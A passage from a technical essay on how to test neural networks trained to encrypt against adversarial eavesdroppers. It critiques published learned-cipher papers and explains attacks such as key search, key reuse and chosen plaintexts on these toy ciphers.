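Even a leak of 0.66 bits per message can expose a password that is sent repeatedly. Suppose Alice sends the same password 101 times, each time under a fresh key, and Eve's mistakes depend on the key rather than on the password. Eve could then take a majority vote on each bit and get more than 99 per cent of the bits right. The leak also grows with the length of the message. Abhisar, Yadav and Mishra (2024) extended the 2016 experiment to messages of up to 1,024 bits. At the same error rate per bit, a 1,024-bit message would leak at least 42 bits.

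The inequality gives only a minimum for the leak, which can be far larger. In the earlier example, where every bit of a 64-bit message is XORed with the same key bit, Eve's error is at chance and the inequality gives zero, although the ciphertext leaks 63 bits.

The 2016 ciphers probably leak nearly everything too. There are about 4.3 billion combinations of a 16-bit message and a 16-bit key, and Alice turns each one into sixteen decimals, which can take far more values than that. Unless many combinations happen to produce exactly the same decimals, each ciphertext belongs to only one message. An attacker with copies of Alice and Bob could then try all 65,536 keys, each time decrypting the ciphertext with Bob, encrypting the result again with Alice, and checking whether the same decimals came back. This would take an ordinary computer about a second and require no training. The same search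 fails against a one-time pad because every key passes the check.

### A student replication

In 2018 the MIT students Modesitt, Henry and colleagues repeated the experiment as their final project for a course on computer and network security. In *Neural Cryptography*, they report somewhat poorer results than the original. The networks converged only when Alice and Bob trained together for a while before Eve joined in, and even then training succeeded less often than in 2016.

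They then gave Eve 50 more epochs, or rounds of training. In one plotted run, Eve eventually recovered nearly 70 per cent of the plaintext, about as much as the best new Eve recovered from the weakest of the 2016 ciphers. The extra training helped Eve in about five trials in six.

Modesitt and colleagues present this as a criticism of the original test, which they say gave new Eves five epochs. That looks like a misreading, since the original gave Eve five restarts of up to 250,000 steps each. They don't say how many steps their own epochs contained, so it is unclear which Eves trained for longer. In both experiments, Eve usually learned something when it got more time.

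Their other result looks much more damaging. They changed the game so that Eve received a message and a possible ciphertext, and had to judge whether the ciphertext was an encryption of that message. Alice and Bob trained against this new Eve 100 times and lost every time, with Eve's accuracy nearly 100 per cent.

How much this means depends on the false ciphertexts, which Modesitt and colleagues never define. To handicap Eve, they added random noise to the false ciphertexts to make them look "more continuous", which suggests that the false ones were strings of −1s and 1s, while Alice's real ones contained decimals. They did use random bits as the false ciphertexts in a similar test on DES, an older standard cipher. If they did the same here, Eve could win by looking for decimals, without learning anything about the message. The noise would not have fixed this, because it would have pushed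 about half of the values outside the range from −1 to 1, and Alice's outputs always stay within that range.

A later experiment fits this explanation. It used networks redesigned so that Alice's outputs were nearly always −1 or 1, and Alice and Bob then learned XOR or its opposite in roughly one run in twelve. But the new design also made XOR much easier to learn, so the change in output format may not be why they learned it.

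The 0 out of 100 result should therefore not count as evidence that the ciphers leak, although other evidence shows that such ciphers do. A fair version of the game would use Alice's encryption of a different message as the false ciphertext. Running the game with the message hidden from Eve would also help. If Eve still won nearly every time, it would only be recognizing a format, which a secure cipher can have. Abadi and Andersen explicitly allowed for ciphertexts with obvious labels.

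### Doing the test well

Five restarts is not many. If one starting point in five leads to a good attack, five restarts will miss it about a third of the time, and it takes fourteen to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Abadi and Andersen suggest starting some Eves from versions saved earlier in training rather than from random weights. Those versions may already have learned something useful about how Alice encrypts.

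The reported score should be the best Eve's, because a real attacker would use the best attack available. But someone who trains fifty Eves and picks the best will partly be picking the luckiest, so the final score should come from new messages that weren't used to choose it. A few thousand messages are enough to detect a small leak. Over 4,096 random 16-bit messages, blind guessing gives an average error of 8 bits with a standard error of about 0.03, so even an average error of 7.9 is probably a real leak.

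At least some of the Eves should be much larger than the original and have different kinds of layers. The tester should also vary the loss. The tester can train another Eve to guess the XOR of two message bits to catch leaks that don't show up in single bits, and a 16-bit message has only 120 pairs to try.

An eavesdropper's success can depend heavily on how much it trains. In *Neural Networks Meet Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Wøien, Catak and colleagues (2024) trained a public-key version in which Bob's keys came from standard elliptic curves. When Eve got one training step per batch, it decrypted 51 to 56 per cent of the bits, and they concluded that the communication was secure against it. When Eve got two steps per batch, it decrypted 61 to 65 per cent. Alice and Bob were still training in both cases and could adapt to the stronger Eve, but they did not reduce its accuracy to chance.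 The run lasted 2,500 iterations, so even the stronger Eve had only about 5,000 steps, a fiftieth of the maximum that each new Eve got in 2016.

For this reason, a tester should plot Eve's success against the amount of training or data instead of reporting one final number. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last point understates what Eve can learn. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can still rise later. When Wøien and colleagues gave Eve two steps per batch, its loss did not start to fall until about iteration 250. Abadi and Andersen say that in their own training, a somewhat random change had to mix the bits slightly before gradient descent could make rapid progress.

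*Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026) gives an example of a flat curve. It tests an encryption scheme built on associative memory, a type of network that recalls stored patterns, with a pseudorandom mask over the ciphertext. Two attackers, an ordinary neural network and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), tried to tell which of ten classes an encrypted message belonged to. Both stayed at 10% accuracy even with an extremely large dataset. With the masking key, both were right nearly every time.

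Using two kinds of attacker and a range of dataset sizes is good practice. The comparison with a known key is less informative. Knowing the key makes the task trivial, so the comparison shows that the attackers can classify unmasked messages, but not that they could break a weak mask. A mask with a known flaw would be a better comparison. The paper warns that the result is not a formal proof of security.

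A flat curve, however long, describes only the attackers that were tested. Ordinary networks would probably produce a flat curve against the parity cipher from the previous section, although Gaussian elimination breaks it easily. More restarts and computing power can rule out bad luck and insufficient training as reasons the attackers failed, but they cannot rule out that an untried method would succeed.

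### Whether recent papers do it

The test takes little compute and was part of the first paper, but much of the later work omits it. Wøien and colleagues trained no new Eve against a finished cipher, and two other learned-cipher papers from 2024 also omit the test.

In semantic communication, neural networks transmit the important features of a text or image instead of its exact bits. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) gauges leakage by the gap between Bob's accuracy and Eve's. During joint training, Eve's accuracy levels off fairly low. That could mean that little usable information remains, or that Alice's changes keep cancelling out what Eve learns.

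*Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation* tested no retrained or larger Eves, and acknowledges that they might reconstruct more. At the lowest noise level tested, its best method cuts Eve's score for reproducing the original wording from 0.233 to 0.071, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the paper also trains a separate network to match what Eve receives with the right sentence out of 512, and for the same method this network's results imply a leak of about 1.2 bits per sentence. The paper treats that figure as a rough indicator, but it suggests that the signal contains information about the sentence that Eve fails to recover.

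In *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built eavesdroppers after the sender was finished. Some had access to the sender's weights, while others could observe only its inputs and outputs. They report success rates of over 80 per cent at reconstructing private images. Their target had no encryption, so they did not break a learned cipher, but the result shows that researchers in this area know how to run such attacks.

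Amir, Suhaimi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid encryption based on a generative adversarial network*, call their cipher secure because the co-trained Eve got only 52.14 per cent of the bits right. Their system first XORs a random 16-bit message with a random 16-bit key, which is already a one-time pad and leaks nothing. It then passes the result and the same key to Alice. Eve's final error in training was 7.446 bits, whereas guessing would average 8. If that figure is an average over one of their batches of 4,096 messages, the difference is too large to be luck, and the networks introduced a leak into a cipher that had none.

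Tyler, Fadul and Reising (2024), in *Transformers*, encrypt 8-bit messages with a cipher they call RANDOM. The co-trained Eve averaged 50 per cent, exactly chance. They argue that the cipher meets the requirements of a one-time pad because its ciphertexts change whenever the key does. But their method generates only 70 keys for 256 possible messages, so by Shannon's theorem the cipher cannot be perfectly secret. Bob decrypts every message correctly, so each ciphertext narrows the message to at most 70 possibilities. That leaves at most $\log_2 70$, or 6.13, bits of uncertainty out of 8, so the cipher leaks at least 1.87 bits per message.

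Retraining Eve would probably not have revealed this. In all sixteen encryptions that Tyler and colleagues list, the ciphertext is the message XORed with a pad that depends on the key. For example, the key 0F (in hexadecimal) always gives the pad 34. They also report that, for every message, each ciphertext bit is 0 under half of the keys and 1 under the other half. If the XOR pattern holds for all messages, each message bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 even after Eve has seen the whole ciphertext. An Eve that guesses bit by bit would then stay at 50 per cent accuracy, regardless of its size or training time.

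## Let the attacker choose the messages

The cipher that Tyler and colleagues trained withstands any Eve that guesses bit by bit, but it would do badly in the single-message indistinguishability game. If its XOR pattern holds for every message, an attacker with a copy of Alice can list every pad the cipher uses by encrypting a string of zeros under each of the 70 keys. In the game, the attacker XORs the ciphertext with each of the two messages it chose and checks which result is on the list. The true message always gives a pad on the list, while a random alternative does so at most 70 times in 256, so the attacker wins at least 86 per cent of the time.

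Coutinho and colleagues used this game in training. Their Eve sees two messages and one ciphertext, and learns to tell which message Alice encrypted. They also made Alice and Bob simple enough that a person can write the trained cipher as a formula and work out exactly what it leaks, regardless of Eve's score.

### A network with a readable formula

XOR works only on whole bits, so gradient descent cannot adjust it gradually. Coutinho and colleagues got around this by turning bits into angles. Their network, CryptoNet, represents 0 as an angle of 0 and 1 as an angle of $\pi$, or half a turn, and adds angles instead of XORing bits. Two half turns make a full turn, which is the same as not turning at all, just as 1 XOR 1 is 0. The conversions between a bit $b$ and an angle $a$ are

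$$a = \arccos(1 - 2b), \qquad b = \frac{1 - \cos a}{2}.$$

A single layer between the two conversions computes each output angle as a weighted sum of all the message and key angles. When every weight is a whole number, each ciphertext bit is the XOR of the message and key bits whose weights are odd. Bits with even weights contribute only full turns, which don't change the output. A weight of one half would turn a 1 into a quarter turn and give an output of 0.5, which is not a bit. The network can represent the one-time pad, along with a great many bad ciphers.

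Alice and Bob use the same CryptoNet with the same weights, so encrypting a message twice with the same key has to return the original. For 16-bit messages the network has 512 weights, about half as many as the 2016 Alice.

After training, Coutinho and colleagues round the weights to whole numbers and check that Alice and Bob can still communicate without errors. The rounding makes the cipher readable, but it also affects security. Suppose training leaves a weight of 0.98 on a message bit and 1.01 on the key bit that hides it:

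| Message bit | Key bit | Output before rounding | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00025 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99901 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99975 | 1 |

Before rounding, each combination has its own output, so anyone who sees enough decimal places can read the message bit. After rounding, a 0 or a 1 in the ciphertext is equally likely for either message bit. The formulas below describe rounded networks, so a proof that one is secure does not cover the unrounded version Eve trained against.

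### Breaking a cipher that beat the ordinary Eve

Coutinho and colleagues first trained Alice and Bob with no Eve. In one 8-bit run, the networks learned an encryption that swapped two pairs of message bits and did not use the key. This is unsurprising because the loss had no term for secrecy.

They then added an ordinary Eve, which tries to reconstruct the message from the ciphertext. Alice and Bob now used the key. Numbering the message bits $p_0$ to $p_7$ and the key bits $k_0$ to $k_7$, one of the ciphers they learned was

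$$
\begin{aligned}
c_0 &= p_0 \oplus k_3, & c_4 &= p_4 \oplus k_1,\\
c_1 &= p_3 \oplus k_0, & c_5 &= p_5 \oplus k_2,\\
c_2 &= p_2 \oplus k_0 \oplus k_3 \oplus k_4 \oplus k_5 \oplus k_6 \oplus k_7, & c_6 &= p_6 \oplus k_2,\\
c_3 &= p_1 \oplus k_0, & c_7 &= p_7 \oplus k_1.
\end{aligned}
$$

Every message bit has a mask, meaning the key bit or combination of key bits that hides it, but some of them share one:

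| Mask | Message bits it hides |
|---|---|
| $k_0$ | $p_1$ and $p_3$ |
| $k_1$ | $p_4$ and $p_7$ |
| $k_2$ | $p_5$ and $p_6$ |
| $k_3$ | $p_0$ |
| $k_0 \oplus k_3 \oplus k_4 \oplus k_5 \oplus k_6 \oplus k_7$ | $p_2$ |

When two bits share a mask, XORing their ciphertexts cancels it:

$$c_1 \oplus c_3 = (p_3 \oplus k_0) \oplus (p_1 \oplus k_0) = p_1 \oplus p_3.$$

In the same way, $c_4 \oplus c_7$ gives $p_4 \oplus p_7$, and $c_5 \oplus c_6$ gives $p_5 \oplus p_6$. These equations hold for every key, so using a fresh key for each message doesn't help. The five masks are independent, so no other combination cancels them, and the cipher leaks exactly three bits of information about each random 8-bit message. The 256 possible keys produce only 32 different pads. In general, a cipher of this type leaks one bit for each message bit beyond the number of independent masks.

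One of the leaks arises because Alice and Bob share a network. This cipher swaps $p_1$ and $p_3$, and decryption has to swap them back using the same masks. Each bit therefore passes through both masks, one during encryption and the other during decryption, and they cancel only if they are identical. Because the two swapped bits must have the same mask, a CryptoNet that swaps two bits can never be a one-time pad.

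None of this helps the ordinary Eve, because each message bit on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even the best possible Eve guesses each bit correctly exactly 50 per cent of the time, so this cipher would be perfect by Abadi and Andersen's ideal objective.

Statistical tests of the ciphertext could also miss this flaw. Meraouche, Dutta and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning multi-party adversarial encryption and its application to secret sharing* that ciphertexts from the 2016 type of network failed several standard randomness tests run by Zhou and colleagues. But this 8-bit cipher would pass if the messages were random, because its ciphertexts would then be perfectly random too. To find the flaw, a tester would have to encrypt one message many times under different keys and notice that only 32 of the 256 possible ciphertexts appear.

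The leak is much worse for real messages, which aren't random. If an attacker knows that $p_7$ is 0, then $c_7$ is $k_1$, and $c_4 \oplus c_7$ is $p_4$. This assumption is realistic because in ASCII, the standard code for plain English text, the top bit of every 8-bit character is 0. Suppose Alice encrypts such text one character at a time, with $p_7$ as the top bit, and never reuses a key. Since $p_6$ is 1 for every letter, the attacker can learn from $p_5 \oplus p_6$ whether a letter is a capital, and from $p_4$ whether it falls in A–O or P–Z. The last leaked bit, $p_1 \oplus p_3$, splits each of those ranges again, leaving between five and eight candidates out of 26. For the word "the", the possible spellings fall from 17,576 to 280, most of which aren't English words. An attacker with a dictionary could probably read a good deal of the text.

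In the single-message indistinguishability game, the attacker can submit 00000000 and 01000000, which differ only in $p_1$. The attacker wins every time, because $c_1 \oplus c_3$ is 0 if Alice encrypted the first message and 1 if she encrypted the second.

Even if someone else picks the two messages at random, the best attacker does almost as well. It compares the three leaked bits with the same three bits of each message. The two messages agree on all three with probability 1/8, in which case the ciphertext is no help and the attacker has to guess. Otherwise it knows the answer, so its chance of winning is

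$$\frac{7}{8} + \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{15}{16}.$$

If a cipher of this type leaks $r$ independent bits, the same calculation shows that the best attacker wins with probability $1 - 1/2^{\,r+1}$, which is 75 per cent for a single leaked bit. The new game is much better for training because it can penalise Alice and Bob for such leaks. Against a cipher with shared masks, an ordinary Eve may have nothing to learn, while a distinguishing Eve can beat chance by at least 25 percentage points.

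### What each Eve produced

Coutinho and colleagues ran 30 trials without an adversary, 60 with the ordinary Eve and 60 with the distinguishing Eve. The table shows how many networks learned the one-time pad, out of those in which Alice and Bob could communicate without errors after rounding.

| Message and key length | No adversary | Ordinary Eve | Distinguishing Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 19 |
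| 8 bits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 bits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 0 of 30 | 4 of 49 | 58 of 59 |

Alice and Bob learned to use the key when trained against the ordinary Eve, but they rarely learned to use a separate part of it for each message bit. If a key bit were picked at random to hide each bit of a 4-bit message, all four picks would differ 9.4 per cent of the time. Training against the ordinary Eve produced separate key bits 10 per cent of the time. At 8 bits, random picks would all differ only 0.24 per cent of the time, but training succeeded 2 times in 18. That is too often to put down to luck, so training must favour separate key bits to some extent, though not reliably.

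Communication also improved with the stronger Eve. Of the 60 networks trained with the ordinary Eve, 11 could not communicate without errors, nine of them at 16 bits. Only one of the 60 trained with the distinguishing Eve had this problem. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that a weak Eve leaves Alice and Bob with too many acceptable ciphers and many poor solutions where gradient descent can get stuck. When only the one-time pad can defeat Eve, gradient descent may reach it more easily. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

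Besides the game, Eve's training and network also changed between the two sets of trials. The ordinary Eve trained on two batches of messages for each batch that Alice and Bob got, and the distinguishing Eve trained on twenty. The distinguishing Eve also had a network designed for its task. Its first layer converts bits to angles and combines them as CryptoNet does, so each of its units can check one XOR relation between the ciphertext and the two messages. Six such checks would be enough for the best possible attack on the 8-bit cipher above, and Eve had 32 units at that length. Coutinho and colleagues kept adding units until Eve was very good at breaking the kinds of cipher that CryptoNet learns.

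So the rise from 4 in 49 to 58 in 59 does not measure the effect of the new game alone. The game was probably necessary, because extra training cannot help an ordinary Eve exploit a leak that does not affect its loss. But the other changes may have been necessary too, since a distinguishing Eve with the wrong layers or too little training might have failed against the same ciphers.

In the first set of trials, Coutinho and colleagues also departed from the 2016 experiment by using Eve's average error over a batch of 128 messages. This removes the protection that Abadi and Andersen's message-by-message penalty offers in theory, so the 2016 networks may have a different rate of shared masks.

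Coutinho and colleagues call the new game a chosen-plaintext attack, but each key still encrypts only one message. *NeuralCPA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the full game, in which Eve can also request other encryptions under the same key, and the one-time pad would fail. Eve's network also receives both messages as inputs instead of choosing them, and it outputs only its guess about which one Alice encrypted. For CryptoNet, the lack of choice makes little difference, since random pairs already expose any shared mask.

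### Why the formula settles the question

In one of the 8-bit ciphers that the distinguishing Eve helped to produce, the masks for $p_0$ to $p_7$ are $k_5, k_7, k_1, k_0, k_2, k_6, k_3$ and $k_4$. Each key bit appears once, so this is a one-time pad with the key bits rearranged. It is perfectly secret regardless of how Eve was trained or how well Eve performed.

The stronger Eve was very useful for finding these ciphers, but Coutinho and colleagues judged the ciphers' security by reading their formulas, not by whether Eve failed. They could read the formula of a finished cipher, so they never trained a new Eve against one. They could not have told from the results alone that most of the wins against the ordinary Eve were worthless. They also had to look at what the networks computed to find the exception among the runs against the distinguishing Eve, a 16-bit network that communicated without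 errors but had not learned the one-time pad.

This worked because every cipher CryptoNet could learn would be a list of XORs. Coutinho and colleagues knew this and built an Eve that checks XORs. They say that an adversary capable of breaking cryptosystems is essential, that designing one in general is "a hard open problem", and that nobody should use such networks in real systems.

They also leave open whether a network could learn to encrypt a long message securely with a short key, as practical ciphers do. A CryptoNet could not, because a key shorter than the message cannot supply enough independent masks, so some XOR of message bits would always leak. A more complicated cipher with a short key might resist every realistic attacker, but we could not prove that just by reading its formula. AES, for example, has a public formula but no proof of security. Cryptographers trust it because experts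 have spent decades trying to break it.

### Training against several attackers

Li and colleagues (2020) strengthened the training game differently, by using three attackers at once. As Meraouche and colleagues describe it, the first attacker is the ordinary Eve. The second tries to recover the message from the ciphertext and the secret key. The third gets a message, its true ciphertext and a random string, and has to identify which of the last two is the encryption. Alice and Bob also have more layers than in 2016.

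The third attacker can detect shared masks. Against the 8-bit cipher above, it could check whether $c_1 \oplus c_3$ equals $p_1 \oplus p_3$, and do the same for the other two pairs. A random string passes all three checks one time in eight, so the best attacker of this kind would win 15 times in 16, the same as in the game with two random messages. This attacker's drawback is that it also rewards Alice for making ciphertexts look random, which secrecy does not require.

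Li and colleagues report that their networks learned one-time pads, and give a formula for a 42-bit example. Meraouche and colleagues reproduce nine of its lines, each of which uses a different key bit as the mask. If the other 33 lines continue the pattern without repeating a key bit, the formula describes a one-time pad. But a formula is weaker evidence for this network than for CryptoNet. Rounding CryptoNet's weights turns it into a list of XORs, so no one has to guess what it does. A network with several layers of curved functions doesn't reduce to XORs this way, so someone has to infer the formula from how the outputs respond to the inputs, and then show that no information remains in the decimals. It is also unclear whether three attackers work better than one. Meraouche and colleagues write that the method of Li and colleagues is more likely to produce a one-time pad than that of Coutinho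 and colleagues, but 58 successes in 60 trials leave little room for improvement, and the messages were of different lengths.

Meraouche and colleagues then combined these ideas by training Alice to send 64-bit messages to three recipients while resisting four attackers: the three from Li and colleagues and the distinguishing Eve from Coutinho and colleagues. After about 45,000 training steps, the recipients decrypted perfectly and all four attackers did no better than chance. They conclude that the cipher is a one-time pad and that it even resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. In such an attack, the attacker can have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted, which none of their attackers could do.

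The paper does not derive a formula from its own networks. The claim rests on the attackers' failure and on the networks being the same as those of Li and colleagues. It is unclear whether they are the same, because the paper describes Alice and the recipients as having the 2016 layers when it reports the results, but assumes the deeper layers when it estimates running time.

The second attacker's failure should have been a warning, because it had the same inputs (the ciphertext and the key), layers and loss as the recipients, yet it still got about half the bits wrong when they got none wrong. With a recipient's weights, it would have decrypted perfectly. It failed only because Alice was training to help the recipients and hinder it. If the cipher has the form of the 42-bit example, someone who knows the keys for about twenty messages could work out which key bit hides which message bit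 by comparing them.

The last two attackers' success rate stayed at 50 per cent throughout training, so there is no sign that they ever broke a cipher. That is suspicious, because the early ciphers were presumably bad and a working attacker should have had some success against them. In the training run that Coutinho and colleagues plotted, their Eve's success rate rose above chance and fell back only when Alice and Bob found the one-time pad.

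Alice's loss also mistakenly stops rewarding Alice once the loss of either of these attackers reaches 0.5, which Meraouche and colleagues take to be the level of random guessing. These attackers' loss is a cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the right answer, so a blind guess between two options gives $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Random guessing gives 0.5 when the loss is an error rate, as in Coutinho and colleagues' work. An attacker with a cross-entropy of 0.5 can still be giving the right answer a probability of 61 per cent, and training no longer pushes Alice to lower it.

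A direct test of the claim would have taken little computation. Abadi and Andersen had already flipped single key bits in 2016 and counted how many ciphertext values changed. In a one-time pad, flipping any of the 64 key bits changes exactly one ciphertext bit, and each key bit changes a different one. If a cipher with binary outputs does this for every message and key, it is perfectly secret when each key is used once, even if we can't interpret the rest of the network. A few thousand random messages and keys would have been enough to find any common exception.

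## Reuse the key and send unexpected inputs

Every favourable result so far assumes that Alice and Bob use a fresh random key for each message. Few people use ciphers that way, because they would need to share a secret key as long as all their future messages combined. They usually agree on one short key and encrypt many messages with it.

### Two messages under one key

Suppose Alice uses the one-time pad with the key 1010 for two messages, 0110 and 0011. The ciphertexts are 1100 and 1001. An eavesdropper who XORs them gets 0101, which is also the XOR of the two messages, because the key cancels:

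$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (P_1 \oplus K) \oplus (P_2 \oplus K) = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

If the eavesdropper already knows that the first message was 0110, XORing it with 0101 gives the second message, 0011.

An attacker who knows neither message can still learn a lot if both are ordinary text. In ASCII, the second-highest bit is 1 for every letter and 0 for a space. If the XOR of two characters has a 1 in that position, one is probably a space and the other a letter, and XORing the result with the code for a space gives the letter. This happens at roughly a quarter of positions in English text. The attacker doesn't learn which message each letter belongs to, but can often work that out from the words.

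All of this applies to the best ciphers in the previous section, because the one-time pads that CryptoNet learned reveal $P_1 \oplus P_2$ whenever Alice reuses a key.

Training could not have penalised weaknesses that key reuse exposes, because Eve's network receives one ciphertext at a time and cannot compare two. Abadi and Andersen did not deliberately reuse keys, but they note that random selection could repeat them. With 16-bit keys, a batch of 4,096 messages contains about 128 pairs that share a key. Repeated keys are also a problem when such a cipher is used as intended, since after about 300 messages there is an even chance that two of them have had the same 16-bit key.

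A more complicated cipher might mix the message and key so thoroughly that XORing two ciphertexts reveals nothing useful. But if it is deterministic, the same message under the same key always produces the same ciphertext, and Cash's two-query attack relies only on this repetition. An eavesdropper can see when Alice repeats a message and, after learning what one ciphertext means, can recognize that message whenever she sends it again. For 16-bit messages, a fixed key turns the cipher into a table with 65,536 entries. Each known message fills in one entry, and an attacker who can choose the messages can fill in the whole table without knowing anything about Alice's weights.

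The usual remedy, which Abadi and Andersen left for further work, is to mix a fresh random value into each encryption. This would not help CryptoNet. Bob does not know the random value, so his network would have to decrypt using XORs of ciphertext bits in which that value cancels. Eve can compute the same XORs, which leaves her with a cipher that has no randomness, and she can recover its pad from a single known message. The random value can only help if the network computes something more complicated than XOR.

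Deterministic public-key encryption is insecure even if Alice sends only one message. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) describes the public-key version of the chosen-plaintext game, in which the attacker receives the public key before naming two messages. The attacker can then encrypt both and see which result matches the ciphertext it is given. If messages are only 16 bits long, it can read any ciphertext by encrypting all 65,536 possible messages and finding the match. Even if the one public-key run that held out in 2016 had found something hard to invert, anyone with a copy of Alice could have read the messages this way, assuming the run used 16-bit messages and no added randomness, as in the main 2016 experiments.

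### Trying every key

The 2016 ciphers also have very short keys. An attacker with a single ciphertext can search all 65,536 keys, as described earlier, but that search relies on the exact decimals in the ciphertext. Alice could prevent the search by rounding each value to a bit, if Bob could still decrypt the rounded ciphertext.

Rounding doesn't help once Alice reuses a key. Suppose the attacker knows Alice's weights and has two messages along with their ciphertexts under the same key. It encrypts the first message under every possible key and keeps the keys that give the right ciphertext. If wrong keys produce more or less random 16-bit ciphertexts, each has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so on average one wrong key survives alongside the right one. The attacker then tests the survivors on the second pair. The expected number of wrong keys that pass both tests is

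$$\frac{65{,}535}{65{,}536^2} \approx \frac{1}{65{,}536},$$

so two known pairs are almost always enough. If two keys encrypt every message identically, the attacker can't tell them apart, but either one will do for reading the messages.

Based on the layer sizes, running Alice once takes about 1,900 multiplications, so the first pass takes about 120 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. With 32-bit messages and keys, the search takes about 25 trillion multiplications, or a few seconds on a graphics card that does ten trillion a second. The 64-bit version would take the same card more than a thousand years, but 10,000 cards would finish in about six weeks. These figures are upper limits on the cipher's strength, since an attacker may find a faster attack than trying every key. Standard ciphers use keys of at least 128 bits.

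Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, because every copy of the software contains the rest and a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. Under that assumption, keeping the networks' weights secret can't make up for a short key. Meraouche and colleagues say that training against an attacker who holds the key pushes Alice towards a cipher that relies partly on those weights. But even secret weights would not protect a reused key if the cipher follows the 42-bit formula that Meraouche and colleagues reproduce, because XORing one known message with its ciphertext gives the whole pad.

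### Randomness tests

*Security analysis and new models on the intelligent symmetric key encryption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined the ciphertexts of the 2016 design. According to Meraouche and colleagues, the ciphertexts failed several standard randomness tests, including NIST's suite, which looks for patterns such as too many ones or overly long runs of the same bit. An overlapping team had already looked at the statistics of the ciphertexts and at stronger adversaries in a short paper, *Automatic Encryption Schemes Based on the Neural Networks* (Zhang, James and colleagues, 2017).

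A failed randomness test is a warning, but it does not break the cipher. If Alice encrypted with a one-time pad and then wrote every bit twice, the ciphertext would fail almost any randomness test and still reveal nothing about the message. Abadi and Andersen had said in advance that they did not require the ciphertext to "look random" to Eve. Alice's last layer limits its outputs to between −1 and 1, and the loss does not reward spreading them evenly over that range.

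Passing the statistical tests would also be weak evidence of security, because the messages in these experiments are random bits and an Alice that sent them unencrypted would pass. *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* concludes that its scheme prevents basic frequency analysis and statistical attacks, which is about as strong a conclusion as statistical testing allows.

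A failed randomness test matters because the pattern it finds in the ciphertext may depend on the message. To check, a tester can choose two messages, encrypt each many thousands of times under random keys, and compare the two collections of ciphertexts with each other instead of with ideal randomness. The tester should compare whole ciphertexts, since ciphers with shared masks look random when each bit is tested separately. Any reliable difference between the collections is a leak, because an attacker could use it to win the single-message indistinguishability game more than half the time.

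### Few published breaks

Hardly anyone has published a known-plaintext or chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher trained against an Eve, and there seems to be no published key-reuse attack on a cipher of the 2016 type. This shouldn't count in the ciphers' favour, because the attacks above are easy to carry out and nobody protects anything valuable with these ciphers, so cryptographers have little reason to write one up.

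The nearest published cases involve image encryption. Perceptual encryption tries to make an image unrecognizable to people while leaving enough information for a neural network to classify it. A hospital, for example, might use it to have a cloud service classify scans that nobody there can view. Some versions use a trained network to do the scrambling. Kashyap, Padhi and Ali (2024), in *Attack GAN (AGAN)*, describe an earlier attack on such versions, in which the attacker collects original images with their encrypted versions and trains a second network to recover the originals. This is a known-plaintext break of a trained encryption network, although the scrambler had not trained against an eavesdropper of the kind Alice faces. The attack works only if the encrypted image keeps some statistical connection to the original.

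Kashyap and colleagues target AVIH, an image encryption method designed to withstand such attacks. Its secret key is a neural network. To encrypt an image, a computer searches for a noisy-looking image that the cloud's classifier treats like the original and that the secret network can turn back into the original. The attacker may know the secret network's design but not its weights or the random seed that set its starting point. AVIH relies on the assumption that a network trained from another seed will have different weights and won't work as a key.

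Kashyap and colleagues trained four such networks from different seeds, two on celebrity faces and two on photographs of everyday objects. They used each as a key to make 10,000 pairs of original and encrypted images, then trained a fifth network on all 40,000 pairs. It learned features that encryptions under different keys have in common, and could reconstruct recognizable originals without the secret network. A single substitute key may well have been useless, but the attackers could use several. Using a new key for every image would probably not have stopped them.

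For comparison, Chang and Case (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, attacked two hand-designed image scramblers. In one of them, the key determines, for each pixel, which of the three colour values to invert (subtract from 255) and how to reorder them. If the user encrypts every image with the same key, an attacker can break the scheme with one chosen image. The attacker submits an image in which every pixel is (10, 20, 30). If a pixel comes back as (235, 30, 10), the attacker knows that the second value was inverted and that the values were reordered to second, third, first. The attacker can then undo these steps at the same position in every other image.

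Chang and Case did not expect a chosen-plaintext attack to work when each image had a new key, so they exploited the fact that neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar colours. Each encrypted pixel has only 48 possible originals (6 orders times 8 combinations of inversions), and choosing the one closest to its neighbour recovers much of the picture. As with the shared masks and English text, a new key was not enough because real messages are not random.

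### Real numbers where the cipher expects bits

The attacks so far use messages of the kind the cipher was designed for. But a neural network computes with real numbers, so an attacker who controls its input can submit 0.1 or −7 where the designer expected a bit. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues showed in *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) that such inputs can break the security of even a network that computes AES correctly.

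They built their networks by hand rather than training them. In the slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir says that attempts to train a network to compute AES had always failed because the network could memorize the examples but not encrypt new messages. So these are attacks on an excellent cipher in an unusual form, not on a learned cipher.

AES begins by XORing each message bit $x$ with a key bit $k$. A natural way to do this in a network is

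$$\text{ReLU}(x-k) + \text{ReLU}(k-x),$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For two bits, this gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, exactly as XOR should. For other numbers, it gives the distance between $x$ and $k$:

| Input $x$ | Result if $k = 0$ | Result if $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

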